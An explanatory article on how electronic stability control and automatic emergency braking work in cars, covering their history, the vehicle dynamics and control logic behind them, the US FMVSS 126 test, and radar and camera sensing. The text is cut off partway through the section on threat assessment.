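# Electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking: how they avoid crashes and what they have done to crash rates

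## What do stability control and automatic braking do, and where did they come from?

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels and reduces engine power to keep a car going where the driver steers. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision ahead from sensor data and the driver has not braked enough. ESC reached production cars in 1995 and AEB in 2003, both on expensive models first. They were among the first widely sold systems to change a car's motion without a command from the driver. Tens of millions of cars now have them, so researchers can use police and insurance records to study their effect on a scale possible for few other safety devices.

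### Two crashes

When a driver enters a left-hand bend on a wet road a little too fast, the rear tyres can slide outwards while the front tyres hold, so the car rotates faster than the bend requires. Unless the slide is stopped, the car ends up sideways and may then leave the road and roll over. A professional driver would correct the slide by steering briefly to the right, but average drivers in a panic are unlikely to manage that, according to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cost-benefit study of ESC, *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007), clearly explains how the system works. ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel, and the drag there pulls the nose back to the right and cancels the extra rotation.

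ESC usually brakes so quickly and smoothly that the driver doesn't notice, according to NHTSA, though a dashboard light may flash. It also intervenes rarely. ESC does not prevent most of the minor bumps of stop-and-go traffic, as Susan Ferguson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, pointed out in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004). It is meant to prevent loss of control at high speed or on a slippery surface.

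If a driver on a straight road is looking at a phone when the traffic ahead has stopped, ESC can't help, because the car is going exactly where the driver is steering it. AEB is designed for this kind of crash. Mercedes-Benz's 2013 models sounded three warning tones, then began partial braking about 1.6 seconds before the likely impact, then braked with full power if the driver still did nothing. At a steady 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in 1.6 seconds.

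Some cars have only the first part of this sequence, forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver that a collision ahead is near but does not brake. Insurers call both FCW and AEB "front crash prevention".

### How much grip there is to work with

Stability control and automatic braking both act through the four patches of rubber where the tyres touch the road, each about the size of a hand. The friction coefficient, usually written μ, measures their grip. It is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the vertical load on the tyre. It is roughly 0.8 or a bit more on dry asphalt, perhaps 0.4 on a very wet road, and 0.1 on ice.

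A heavier car presses harder on its tyres but also needs more force to slow it, so the weight roughly cancels out. The maximum acceleration any car can achieve when braking or cornering is therefore μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. This means a car at speed *v* needs a distance of at least *v*²/(2μg) to stop, and it can take a bend of radius *r* no faster than √(μg*r*).

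With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8, stopping takes 12 metres from 50 km/h and 49 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. Halving μ doubles both distances. The limit on a bend with a 60-metre radius is about 78 km/h at 0.8 and about 55 km/h at 0.4, which is how a driver who takes the same bend every day can lose control on it in the rain.

Braking and turning draw on the same grip. The braking force points along the tyre and the cornering force points across it, and it is their combination that cannot exceed the limit:

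F(braking)² + F(cornering)² ≤ (μ × load)²

A tyre that is using 80 percent of its grip to turn has 60 percent left for braking, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A tyre that is using all of its grip to turn has none left, so a driver who brakes hard at that moment loses cornering force and runs wide. (Real tyres grip slightly differently lengthwise and sideways, so this is an approximation, but it is close enough for most purposes.) The extreme case is a locked wheel, where friction acts against the direction of the skid whichever way the wheel is pointing, so steering has almost no effect.

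Most people never get near the conditions in which ESC is needed. According to NHTSA, ordinary cars on dry pavement respond in proportion to the steering up to a sideways acceleration of about 0.5g, and ordinary drivers learn their habits within that range. The car's response changes and may lag beyond it, and those habits stop working. ESC extends the range in which they work. It cannot add grip, however, so a car going too fast for a bend will still drift off the road, though without spinning.

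### From antilock brakes to stability control

Engineers solved the locked wheel first of these problems. Bosch, the German parts supplier, patented an antilock system in 1936, but nobody could yet build one that reacted fast enough. Another German firm, Teldix, took up the idea in 1964 and brought it to Daimler-Benz two years later. Teldix's first version worked in winter trials, but the electronics did not last. In 1973 Bosch, which had learned to make circuits that survive in a car through its work on electronic fuel injection, bought half of Teldix. The antilock braking system (ABS) went on sale in 1978 in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class.

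ABS has speed sensors at the wheels and valves in the brake lines. When a wheel slows down much faster than the car could, it is about to lock, and a valve lets pressure out of that wheel's brake. The wheel picks up speed, the pressure returns, and the cycle repeats, up to 40 times a second according to Bosch. In a demonstration in Mercedes-Benz's *40 years of assistance systems*, a 1978 car without ABS locks its front wheels and slides straight through a row of foam blocks, while one with ABS stays steerable under full braking.

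Traction control came next, to correct the opposite fault, a driven wheel that spins under power. Mercedes-Benz dates its version to 1985, in a company history that Auto Connected Car News published as *MB History of Safety Since 1978* (2019), while Bosch dates its own to 1986. The system uses the same wheel-speed sensors to detect the spin, then reduces engine power and brakes the spinning wheel. Braking the wheel required a change to the brake hydraulics. Electronic Design's *NHTSA tips the scale for electronic stability* explains that ABS can only release pressure that the driver has applied. Traction control can add pressure even when the driver's foot is off the pedal, though only at the driven wheels.

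ESC extended this to all four wheels. Bosch engineers had the first ideas, based on ABS, in 1983. According to the company's anniversary timeline, a development team started work in July 1984, and a joint project with Daimler-Benz followed in 1992, with a deadline of 36 months. The S-Class went on sale with the system in September 1995. Anton van Zanten, who led the work at Bosch, recalled in Mercedes-Benz's history that at first none of the carmakers wanted it. *VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch* (van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff, 1995) describes a system that compares the motion the driver wants with the car's actual motion and adjusts engine torque and brake pressures "using traction control components". The new parts were some extra valves and the sensors for steering angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. Continental,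 a competing supplier, went through the same sequence of inventions and also reached ESC in 1995.

Adding ESC to a vehicle that had ABS cost less than ABS itself because much of the hardware was already in place. NHTSA estimated the cost per vehicle, in 2005 dollars, at $368 for ABS and another $111 for ESC.

ESC went from a luxury to ordinary equipment largely because of an embarrassing failure for Mercedes-Benz. In 1997 its newly launched A-Class, a small and rather tall car, rolled over in a swerving test for a Swedish motoring magazine. The company responded by making ESC standard on the A-Class, and by the autumn of 1999 on all its cars. In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) required manufacturers to fit ESC to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2011.

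### Adding a view of the road ahead

An ESC system measures only the car itself, so AEB needed a sensor that could detect what was ahead. Carmakers introduced forward sensors mostly for convenience. Mitsubishi offered a laser-based distance warning in Japan as early as 1992, with no control over throttle or brakes, but the larger market was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Toyota's luxury Lexus LS400 had a laser version in Japan from 1997. *Development of Laser Radar Cruise Control System* (1998), the engineers' paper on it, acknowledged that millimetre-wave radar could recognise things better and objected mainly to its price.

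Mercedes-Benz's Distronic system of 1998 used radar with a range of 150 metres and could apply up to 20 percent of braking power, according to WardsAuto's *Smart Cruise* (1998). The article lists Bosch's traction control and stability control as related components of the system. The radar measured the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the car could already brake without the driver pressing the pedal.

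A study of drivers in emergencies found that they often brake quickly but too softly. This led to Brake Assist, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in 1996. It recognises an emergency from how the driver's foot leaves the accelerator and hits the brake pedal, then builds up full brake pressure. Toyota later combined this idea with radar in a system called "Pre-crash Safety", which it announced in June 2002 (Toyota press release, 2002) and put on sale the following February in the Harrier, a sport utility vehicle. When the radar indicated that a collision was imminent, the system tightened the front seat belts and prepared extra braking force, according to The Japan Times' *Toyota launches revamped Harrier SUV with crash radar* (2003). The driver still had to touch the brake pedal before the system applied that force.

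Honda (2003) announced its Collision Mitigation Brake System in May for the new Inspire sedan. The system monitored a 16-degree arc out to about 100 metres. When the gap to the vehicle ahead grew too short, a buzzer sounded and the word "BRAKE" lit up. If the gap kept shrinking, the car braked lightly and tugged the seat belt two or three times. Once a collision was unavoidable, it pulled the belt tight and braked hard. The system sent its braking commands to the hydraulic unit of the car's stability control.

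Both companies advertised a world first, and both claims were defensible. Toyota's was the first pre-crash system to use millimetre-wave radar. Honda's was the first to brake before the driver did, so the Inspire was the first car with AEB in the full sense. Neither system had much commercial impact. Toyota had sold fewer than 90 of its systems when CBS News reported on the Honda in *New Car Warns Of Impending Crash* that June.

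The Inspire would not stop itself. Honda engineer Kenji Kodaka told CBS News that Japanese regulations forbade it, and that the technology for a car to judge its surroundings well enough to stop safely by itself was still some way off. Early AEB was meant to reduce the speed of a crash, and this remained partly true for years. The staged system that Bosch put into production in 2010 warned the driver, braked partially to gain time and strengthened the driver's own braking. If the driver never reacted, the system braked fully, but too late to do more than make the collision less severe.

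In 2004 Lexus sold adaptive cruise control and a pre-crash system as a single option on its LS430, with one radar serving both (Lexus, 2004). The cruise control worked the throttle and brakes through the stability control system (SMMT, 2004). In January 2005 Honda announced that it would bring its system to the United States that autumn on the Acura RL, and Mercedes-Benz followed with its own automatic brake in 2006.

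### Intervening and driving

Adaptive cruise control and AEB can share a radar and a brake unit, but engineers classify them differently. The usual scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can do all of it anywhere. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, is Level 1 because it performs part of the driving continuously. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) excludes ESC and AEB from its classification of driving automation because they only provide "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations". SAE International's *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2023) puts such systems at Level 0.

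A system counts as automation when the driver has handed over a continuing task to it, regardless of how forcefully it acts. The first Distronic therefore counts, although it used only a fifth of the available braking, while an AEB system does not, even though it may use all of it. With adaptive cruise control, the driver hands over routine speed adjustment but still steers and must watch the road. Under SAE's text, a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

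A driver with ESC and AEB still has to choose the speed, steer and look ahead. The systems intervene only when one of these tasks has gone wrong in a particular way. ESC will not help a driver who dozes off and drifts gently onto the verge, because its sensors detect no loss of control.

### Who studies the results

Four American organisations produce much of the evidence on crash rates. IIHS is a nonprofit that studies how to reduce deaths, injuries and damage on the roads. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), analyses insurance data by make and model. IIHS's *Research areas* states that car insurers and their associations pay for both entirely. NHTSA is a federally funded part of the US Department of Transportation. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), formed in 2018, combines carmakers' records of each vehicle's equipment with police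 crash reports, and is funded entirely by the Department of Transportation.

Insurers want fewer claims, but they do not sell the equipment, and a feature that fails to reduce claims is no use to them. PARTS is more open to conflicts of interest because its carmaker members do sell the equipment. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, every decision needs the agreement of all participants. The MITRE Corporation, an independent nonprofit, does the analysis and gives the carmakers only pooled and anonymised results.

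## How does stability control keep a car on its path?

Electronic stability control calculates how fast the car should be rotating, given its speed and the angle of the steering wheel, and uses a sensor to measure how fast it is actually rotating. If the two rates differ by more than a set amount, the system brakes a wheel to bring them together. It then measures again and adjusts the braking, a process engineers call a closed loop. In *A Mixed Sideslip Yaw Rate Stability Controller for Over-Actuated Vehicles*, Gimondi, Corno and Savaresi ran their loop 100 times a second on an electric sport utility vehicle (SUV), using a motor at each wheel instead of the brakes.

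### What the sensors measure

Stability control uses speed and steering-wheel angle to determine what the driver wants the car to do, and yaw rate and lateral acceleration to determine what the car is doing (Dang, 2007, *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*).

In an example from NHTSA, a car that takes 10 seconds to drive halfway round a circle turns through 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second. At twice the speed on the same circle, its yaw rate is 36 degrees per second.

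Lateral acceleration provides a check that doesn't involve the steering wheel at all. A car going round a circle of radius *R* at speed *v* has a lateral acceleration *a* of *v*²/*R* and a yaw rate *r* of *v*/*R*. In a steady bend, therefore,

*r* = *a*/*v*

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², the yaw rate should be 0.2 radians per second. If the sensor reads 0.3, the car is rotating into the bend nearly 6 degrees per second faster than its path is curving, though the driver may not feel it yet.

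The angle that builds up in this way, between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, is called the sideslip angle. It is the arctangent of the car's sideways speed divided by its forward speed. It stays within about 2 degrees in normal driving and reaches 90 when the car slides broadside. Ordinary cars have no sensor for sideslip, so the computer must estimate it. The difference between *a*/*v* and *r* gives its rate of change, but adding that up over time also accumulates small sensor errors.

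### The yaw rate the driver is asking for

To turn a steering angle into a target, engineers usually simplify the car to a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel on the centre line. In a steady turn, this "single-track" model gives

*r* = *v*δ / (*L* + *Kv*²)

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and *L* is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles in metres. *K* is the understeer gradient, which describes how the car's response to steering changes with speed. Song (2026), in *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization*, writes it as

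*K* = (*m*/*L*) × (*ℓ*r/*C*f − *ℓ*f/*C*r)

where *m* is the car's mass and *ℓ*f and *ℓ*r are the distances from its centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. *C*f and *C*r are the cornering stiffnesses of the axles: how much sideways force the tyres produce for each radian between the direction they point and the direction they move.

At walking pace, *Kv*² is close to zero and the yaw rate is just *v*δ/*L*, which follows from geometry alone. At higher speeds, a car with a positive *K* turns less than this for the same steering angle. Carmakers want a positive *K* because with a negative one, the bottom of the fraction would shrink to zero as the car sped up, and at that speed even a tiny turn of the steering wheel could start a spin. The figures Gimondi and colleagues give for their 2.6-tonne SUV work out to a *K* of about 0.0017.

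Suppose a car has a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a *K* of 0.003, and is travelling at 25 m/s with its front wheels turned by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Then

*r* = (25 × 0.05) / (2.8 + 0.003 × 25²) = 1.25 / 4.675 ≈ 0.27 rad/s

This is about 15 degrees per second, on a path with a radius of about 94 metres.

A car is understeering when it rotates more slowly than the target. Its front tyres are sliding, and it drifts towards the outside of the bend. A car is oversteering when it rotates faster than the target. Its rear tyres are sliding outwards, and it may spin. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) uses these definitions. The US regulation, NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), instead compares the car's yaw rate with the purely geometric value. By that definition, any car with a positive *K* understeers a little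 in every bend. A controller that tried to correct this would brake in every bend, so its target has to include *K*.

### Lowering the target on a slippery road

The bicycle formula does not include friction. To rotate steadily at 0.27 rad/s at 25 m/s, the car in the example needs a lateral acceleration of *vr*, or 6.7 m/s². Dry asphalt with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8 can provide that. On a wet road with a μ of 0.5, the limit is μ*g*, or 4.9 m/s², so the highest yaw rate the car can sustain is

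*r*(max) = μ*g*/*v* = (0.5 × 9.8) / 25 ≈ 0.20 rad/s

The controller therefore has to lower its target from 0.27 to 0.20 or less. Song describes a controller with this cap, while Gimondi and colleagues set theirs at 85 percent of it, or 0.17 here.

If the target stayed at 0.27, the controller would treat the 0.07 shortfall as understeer and try to rotate the car further into the bend. The tyres could not curve the path any more tightly, so the nose would turn in while the car kept sliding along its old line, and the system would help cause a spin. Gimondi and colleagues calculated that on a very slippery surface, a controller that assumed full grip and relied only on yaw rate would make the car rotate about three times as fast as it should.

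However, μ is hard to estimate quickly and precisely. The car's lateral acceleration shows how much grip the tyres are using, but not how much is left. Gimondi and colleagues avoided estimating μ by designing a controller that assumes it is 1 everywhere. When the car rotates in the direction the driver is steering, but more slowly than the target, the controller uses the measured yaw rate as the target. The error is then zero, so the system does not intervene. This prevents the controller from causing a spin by aiming for too high a yaw rate, but it also means the controller does not correct understeer. They accepted this because they considered understeer less dangerous than oversteer.

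Song tried to correct the target. He trained a diffusion model, a kind of machine learning model better known for generating images, to predict how far off the bicycle formula would be at a given speed and steering angle. The corrected target kept the car stable in low-friction manoeuvres where the fixed formula set the target too high. This result has so far been shown in simulation, with a controller that acts through the steering and not the brakes.

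### Why yaw rate is not enough

A car can rotate at the right rate while sliding sideways. Gimondi and colleagues simulated a swerve on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1, about as slippery as ice. A controller that tracked only yaw rate brought the rotation back under control, but the sideslip angle kept growing. When the controller switched off, the car began to rotate again.

When the controller then tracked an equal blend of yaw rate and sideslip, the sideslip stayed small. The controller cannot set yaw rate and sideslip independently, because a brake or motor at the wheels can only add a turning moment, which changes both. Giving sideslip more weight makes the car steadier but less responsive to steering. A controller designed only to hold sideslip at zero would make the car go straight on.

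### When the system steps in

Sensors are noisy and the bicycle model is crude, so there is always some error. A controller has to ignore small errors, or it would apply the brakes in ordinary bends. The system that Gimondi and colleagues built switches on when the error passes a threshold and switches off only after the error has stayed below a lower threshold for half a second. Without the gap between the two thresholds, it might switch rapidly on and off.

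*Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete working example of ESC on a full-size driverless race car. The system intervenes only if the errors in yaw rate and sideslip both exceed their thresholds and the speed and the sideslip angle itself are also high enough. The thresholds change with speed, because a car normally has more yaw and more sideslip in a slow, tight corner. The team set all of them by hand, using simulations and track data, to balance the lap time lost to needless braking against the risk of a spin.

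Once active, the controller calculates a correction for each of the two errors, based on the error's size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. It adds the corrections to get a turning moment, which it converts into brake pressures. Insurance-Canada.ca reported in 2004 that makers of road cars used similar hardware but programmed it differently, so some systems intervened sooner or slowed the car more.

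### Which wheel to brake

Braking one wheel turns the car's nose towards that wheel's side. The turning moment equals the braking force multiplied by the sideways distance from the wheel to the car's centre line. In the SUV that Gimondi and colleagues modelled, the front wheels are 0.83 metres from the centre line, so a braking force of 4,000 newtons at one of them would produce a moment of about 3,300 newton-metres. This would change the SUV's yaw rate by about 10 degrees per second within a quarter of a second, given its resistance to rotation (a moment of inertia of 4,591 kg m²).

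Because braking and cornering share the same grip, braking a wheel also reduces its cornering force. At the front, cornering force pulls the nose into the bend, and losing some of it turns the nose outwards. At the rear, cornering force holds the tail in, and losing some lets the tail swing out, which points the nose further into the bend. Drag and lost cornering force can therefore work together or against each other, depending on the wheel. In a left-hand bend the effects are:

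| Wheel braked | Drag turns the nose | Lost cornering force turns the nose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right front (outer) | right | right | strong correction against a spin |
| Left rear (inner) | left | left | strong correction against ploughing on |
| Left front (inner) | left | right | effects oppose each other |
| Right rear (outer) | right | left | effects oppose each other |

This is why ESC brakes the outer front wheel when the car begins to spin and the inner rear wheel when it continues straight instead of turning. Braking the outer rear wheel in a spin would reduce grip at the rear, which is already sliding. Cornering also shifts weight onto the outer front wheel, so it can brake harder than the others before it locks.

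A single manoeuvre may need both corrections. NHTSA says that in a double lane change, the same car is just as likely to understeer in one phase and oversteer in another. Pitschi and colleagues describe how the race car's ESC also switched sides when too much throttle out of a left-hand corner started a spin. The system first braked the outer front wheel. Once the sideslip had fallen, it braked the inner front wheel, then the outer one again, until the yaw rate was back on target.

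A skilled driver could try to do the same with the steering, but near the limit of grip, turning the front wheels further adds very little cornering force, and so very little turning moment. Braking one wheel still works, because a tyre already using all its grip can produce braking force in place of some of its cornering force. NHTSA concluded that ESC gives ordinary drivers a stronger means of control than experts have without it.

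### Why engine power is cut as well

If a car is going too fast to follow its path, turning it back towards that path does not help much. The cornering force a bend requires rises with the square of the speed, so slowing down by 10 percent reduces the force by 19 percent. ESC therefore reduces engine power and, if necessary, brakes more wheels, while still braking unevenly enough to turn the car.

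Cutting power also gives the driven tyres more grip for cornering. In a rear-wheel-drive car that is spinning under acceleration, the throttle may have started the slide. NHTSA left engine control out of its proposed rule but added it to the final one, noting that most of the cars in its crash studies already had it.

Not every electronic stability control (ESC) design needs to reduce engine power. Pitschi and colleagues left the throttle of their race car alone and braked against the engine. They could control the turbocharged engine only through its airflow, which responded more slowly than the brakes. The brakes still took about 150 milliseconds to respond, compared with 30 for the steering, so the team added a separate system that countersteers before the ESC activates.

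### Preventing rollovers

ESC prevents rollovers mainly by keeping cars on the road. Few cars roll over from cornering force alone. In an audit of American crashes from 1992 to 1996, cited by NHTSA, about 95 percent of single-vehicle rollovers began when something such as a kerb, a pothole or soft soil tripped the vehicle. A car that doesn't slide sideways off the road is unlikely to encounter most of these hazards.

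Some vehicles also have roll stability control, which estimates how far the body is leaning. If the inner wheels are about to lift, it brakes one or both outer wheels. The braked tyres then produce less of the cornering force that is tipping the vehicle over. NHTSA did not require the system in 2007 because there was too little data on whether it worked.

### What it cannot do

ESC cannot add grip. The bend in the worked example has a radius of about 94 metres, and at a μ of 0.5 no car can take it faster than about 77 km/h. The driver is doing 90 km/h. On a straight road, full braking would remove the extra 13 km/h in 17 metres. In the bend, the tyres are already using their grip to turn, so the car takes longer to slow down and runs wide as it does. It will stay on the road only if there is enough room.

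A human driver might have seen the bend and braked before it, but ESC has only the steering wheel as evidence of where the road goes. It starts to act once the car has begun to depart from what the driver is steering for. (Engineers can also use single-wheel braking to help a driver steer round an obstacle, but this takes sensors that look ahead.)

### The American standard and its steering test

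Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126 (FMVSS 126) specifies what an ESC system must contain and sets a test of how the car behaves. It applies to cars, vans, pickups, SUVs and small buses rated at up to 4,536 kg fully loaded. The system must be able to brake all four wheels individually, determine yaw rate, estimate sideslip or its rate of change, monitor the steering and reduce engine torque. It must work at 20 km/h and above, except in reverse.

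NHTSA specified equipment as well as performance, although regulators usually prefer to specify results and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. It could not devise a practical, repeatable test for understeer, in which a car ploughs straight on instead of following the steering, and expected that developing one would take several more years. It considered waiting or leaving understeer out of the rule, but rejected both options on safety grounds. The rule instead requires an algorithm that limits understeer, and manufacturers must explain on request how it works. Because the road test covers only oversteer and responsiveness, understeer control is checked through documents rather than measured.

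Testers first measure how sensitive the car's steering is. While the car travels at a steady 80 km/h, a machine slowly turns the steering wheel, and the testers work out the angle, called *A* in the standard, that produces a lateral acceleration of 0.3g. Scaling the test to *A* makes the swerves comparable for a van with slow steering and a sports car with quick steering.

The "sine with dwell" manoeuvre comes next. The car coasts at 80 km/h while the machine steers one way, then the other, following a sine wave at 0.7 cycles per second. It holds the wheel still for half a second at the second peak, then returns it to straight ahead. The whole movement takes just under two seconds and resembles a sudden lane change. The first run uses an amplitude of 1.5*A*, and each later run adds 0.5*A*, up to 6.5*A* or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, with a ceiling of 300 degrees. The testers run one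 series starting to the left and another to the right. Most vehicles without ESC spin out at some point in the series.

To pass NHTSA's test, a car must stop rotating soon after the steering wheel is straight again. One second after the steering ends, its yaw rate must be no more than 35 percent of the peak it reached after the steering reversed, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20 percent. A car that peaks at 40 degrees per second, for example, must be rotating at no more than 14 degrees per second after one second and 8 after 1.75 seconds.

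A car that barely responded to its steering would pass easily but could not steer around an obstacle. The standard therefore requires the car to move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering, which is roughly when the steering wheel reaches its second peak. Vehicles rated above 3,500 kg must move at least 1.52 metres. This requirement applies only to runs with an amplitude of 5*A* or more.

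The test takes place on dry pavement with a peak friction coefficient of 0.9, so a controller can pass without any means of estimating friction, even though a wrong target does the most harm on slippery roads. Gimondi and colleagues' yaw-rate-only controller passed the standard test in simulation and failed only in the run at a friction coefficient of 0.1 in which the sideslip kept growing.

Manufacturers may fit a switch that turns ESC off, because a driver stuck in sand or using snow chains may need the wheels to spin. With a few exceptions for off-road modes, the system must come back on each time the driver restarts the car. A warning light must come on when ESC is off or faulty.

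NHTSA first proposed that 30, 60 and then 90 percent of each manufacturer's new light vehicles should comply in the three years before the rule took full effect. It raised these shares to 55, 75 and 95 percent after seeing carmakers' production plans. The phase-in began on 1 September 2008, and all new light vehicles had to comply from 1 September 2011, except that companies that alter vehicles or finish them in several stages had until September 2012. The executive summary of *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) misprints the general date as 2012, but the abstract and background chapter correctly give 2011.

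According to CarSim's *The Sine with Dwell Test*, the United Nations largely copied the American requirements into its Regulation 13-H, which the European Union applies. Canada's version, Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), also still includes the sine with dwell test.

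## How does automatic braking decide when to brake?

An AEB system compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop, and brakes hard when the two are about equal. It has only a few seconds to detect the obstacle, measure how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing, and predict whether the car will hit it.

### What radar measures

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. An echo from a car 50 metres ahead arrives after a third of a microsecond. If the gap is closing, the Doppler effect also raises the echo's frequency slightly. Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, where a closing speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) raises the frequency by about 13 kilohertz. Radar therefore directly measures distance and closing speed, the two quantities AEB needs most. It also works in low light and fog, which *Classification Of Automotive Targets Using Inverse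 Synthetic Aperture Radar Images* (2021) gives as its main advantage over a camera.

Radar is much worse at measuring direction. Its angular resolution depends on the size of the antenna array. *RadarOSV* (2026) gives about 14 degrees for an array of 8 elements and 1.3 degrees for one of 86. At 30 metres, 14 degrees spans about 7 metres, or two lanes, so the echoes of two cars side by side can merge and the radar may get their speeds wrong. The larger array can separate objects 0.7 metres apart at 30 metres, but at 100 metres they have to be more than 2 metres apart.

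### Why stopped cars and bridges are hard for radar

For moving traffic, closing speed makes up for much of this weakness. If a car travelling at 25 m/s follows another at 20 m/s, the gap between them closes at 5 m/s. The gap to any stationary object straight ahead closes at 25 m/s, so the car in front stands out from its surroundings.

A stopped car does not. As *RaMOD* (2026) explains, the closing speed of any stationary object depends only on the radar's own speed *v* and the angle θ between the object and the direction of travel:

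closing speed = *v* cos θ

A car travelling at 25 m/s approaches a stopped car straight ahead at 25 m/s and a guardrail post 10 degrees to the side at 24.6 m/s. Because these speeds are so similar, the system has to tell the two objects apart mainly by direction, which radar measures badly. Very slow objects cause similar trouble. *RadarOSV* reports failures in which its model classed pedestrians and queuing cars moving at less than 2 m/s as static background.

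Radar can have difficulty distinguishing bridges and overhead signs from obstacles on the road. If the radar is half a metre above the road and a sign hangs at 5 metres, the sign is only 2.6 degrees above the radar's horizontal at a distance of 100 metres. Where the road dips, the sign may be straight ahead. If the radar has poor vertical resolution, the sign's echo is then similar to that of a stopped lorry in the car's lane. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites a survey in which Tesla customers reported "phantom braking", some of it caused by overhead structures. Guard rails and tunnel walls can also reflect the signal and create false objects. These can persist over several measurements, so the system can't remove them just by ignoring anything that appears only once.

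Making the system ignore radar echoes from stationary objects would stop it from braking for bridges, but also for stopped cars. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that reprints the current United Nations (UN) rules on AEB, allows for this problem by setting its speed-reduction requirements for roads without overhead obstructions close to the vehicle or surroundings that strongly reflect radar.

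### What the camera adds

A camera captures much finer angular detail than radar, so its image shows what an object is and which lane it is in. AEB relies on machine learning most when interpreting these images. Engineers train a neural network on large numbers of labelled images, and the network then marks the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each new image.

Distance is harder to measure with a single camera. The system can infer it from how far below the horizon an object meets the road, but for a camera 1.3 metres above the ground, moving the object from 50 to 55 metres away changes that angle by only 0.14 degrees. The car's body can pitch by more than that when it brakes. Glare, heavy rain and darkness degrade the image.

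Machine learning can also help with radar. *DeepHybrid* (2022) describes a network that sorts radar targets into cars, pedestrians, two-wheelers and "overridable" objects. The last class included a drinks can and short pieces of metal that fit between the wheels. Such objects can produce a radar echo, but a car should not make an emergency stop for them.

### Combining the sensors and tracking the object

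Carmakers publish little about their software, but *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a complete system in detail. The researchers built it on a golf cart, with a commercial car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal.

Their software first merges radar echoes that are close together and have similar speeds, since one object often returns several. It then tracks each object with a Kalman filter, a standard method that smooths out noise by predicting the object's next position and taking a value between the prediction and the new reading. The system treats an object as real only after it has appeared in three consecutive radar updates, which removes most ghost echoes.

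Next, the software calculates where the object should appear in the camera image and checks only that small area. According to Akula and colleagues, most deployed systems use a neural network to confirm the object is there. Their own system instead counts the pixels that lie on an edge and accepts the object if they make up at least 2.5 percent of the area. The camera does not identify the object, because the radar has already located it.

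Each of these checks takes time. A Bosch simulation study, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), allows 200 milliseconds for the sensors to detect and classify another vehicle. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

### Predicting the car's path

On a bend, an object straight ahead may not be in the car's path, because the car will turn before reaching it. The system can estimate the radius of the path by dividing speed by yaw rate, using sensors the car already has for stability control. On a path of radius *R*, an object straight ahead at distance *d* is roughly *d*²/(2*R*) to the side of that path. With a radius of 250 metres and an object 50 metres away, that is 5 metres, more than the width of a lane.

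The system must then determine whether the object is inside the corridor that the car's body will sweep through. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of drawing this corridor in simulated turns, with an obstacle at the outer edge of the vehicle's path. With a simple strip, the system often missed the obstacle, and with a parallelogram, it detected the obstacle too late to stop. The system detected the obstacle and avoided the collision every time only when the corridor was calculated from the movement of all four corners of the car's body.

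A corridor that is too wide causes the opposite error, unnecessary braking. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a simulated driverless car used a camera to detect obstacles. The first version of its braking rule acted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing had gone wrong, mostly because the boxes that the detector drew around cars parked at the kerb were wider than the cars and stuck out into the corridor.

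Both of these systems had an advantage over AEB in an ordinary car because they could use the driverless car's planned path. When a person is driving, AEB has to assume that the driver will keep steering roughly the same way, even though the driver may be about to turn.

### Turning an object into a threat

The most common measure of danger is time to collision (TTC), the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that is 27.8 metres from a stopped van has a TTC of 2 seconds.

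TTC alone does not show how hard the car has to brake. For that, the system can calculate the required deceleration, the constant rate of braking that would stop the car just short of the obstacle. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, it is

*a*(required) = *v*²/(2*d*)

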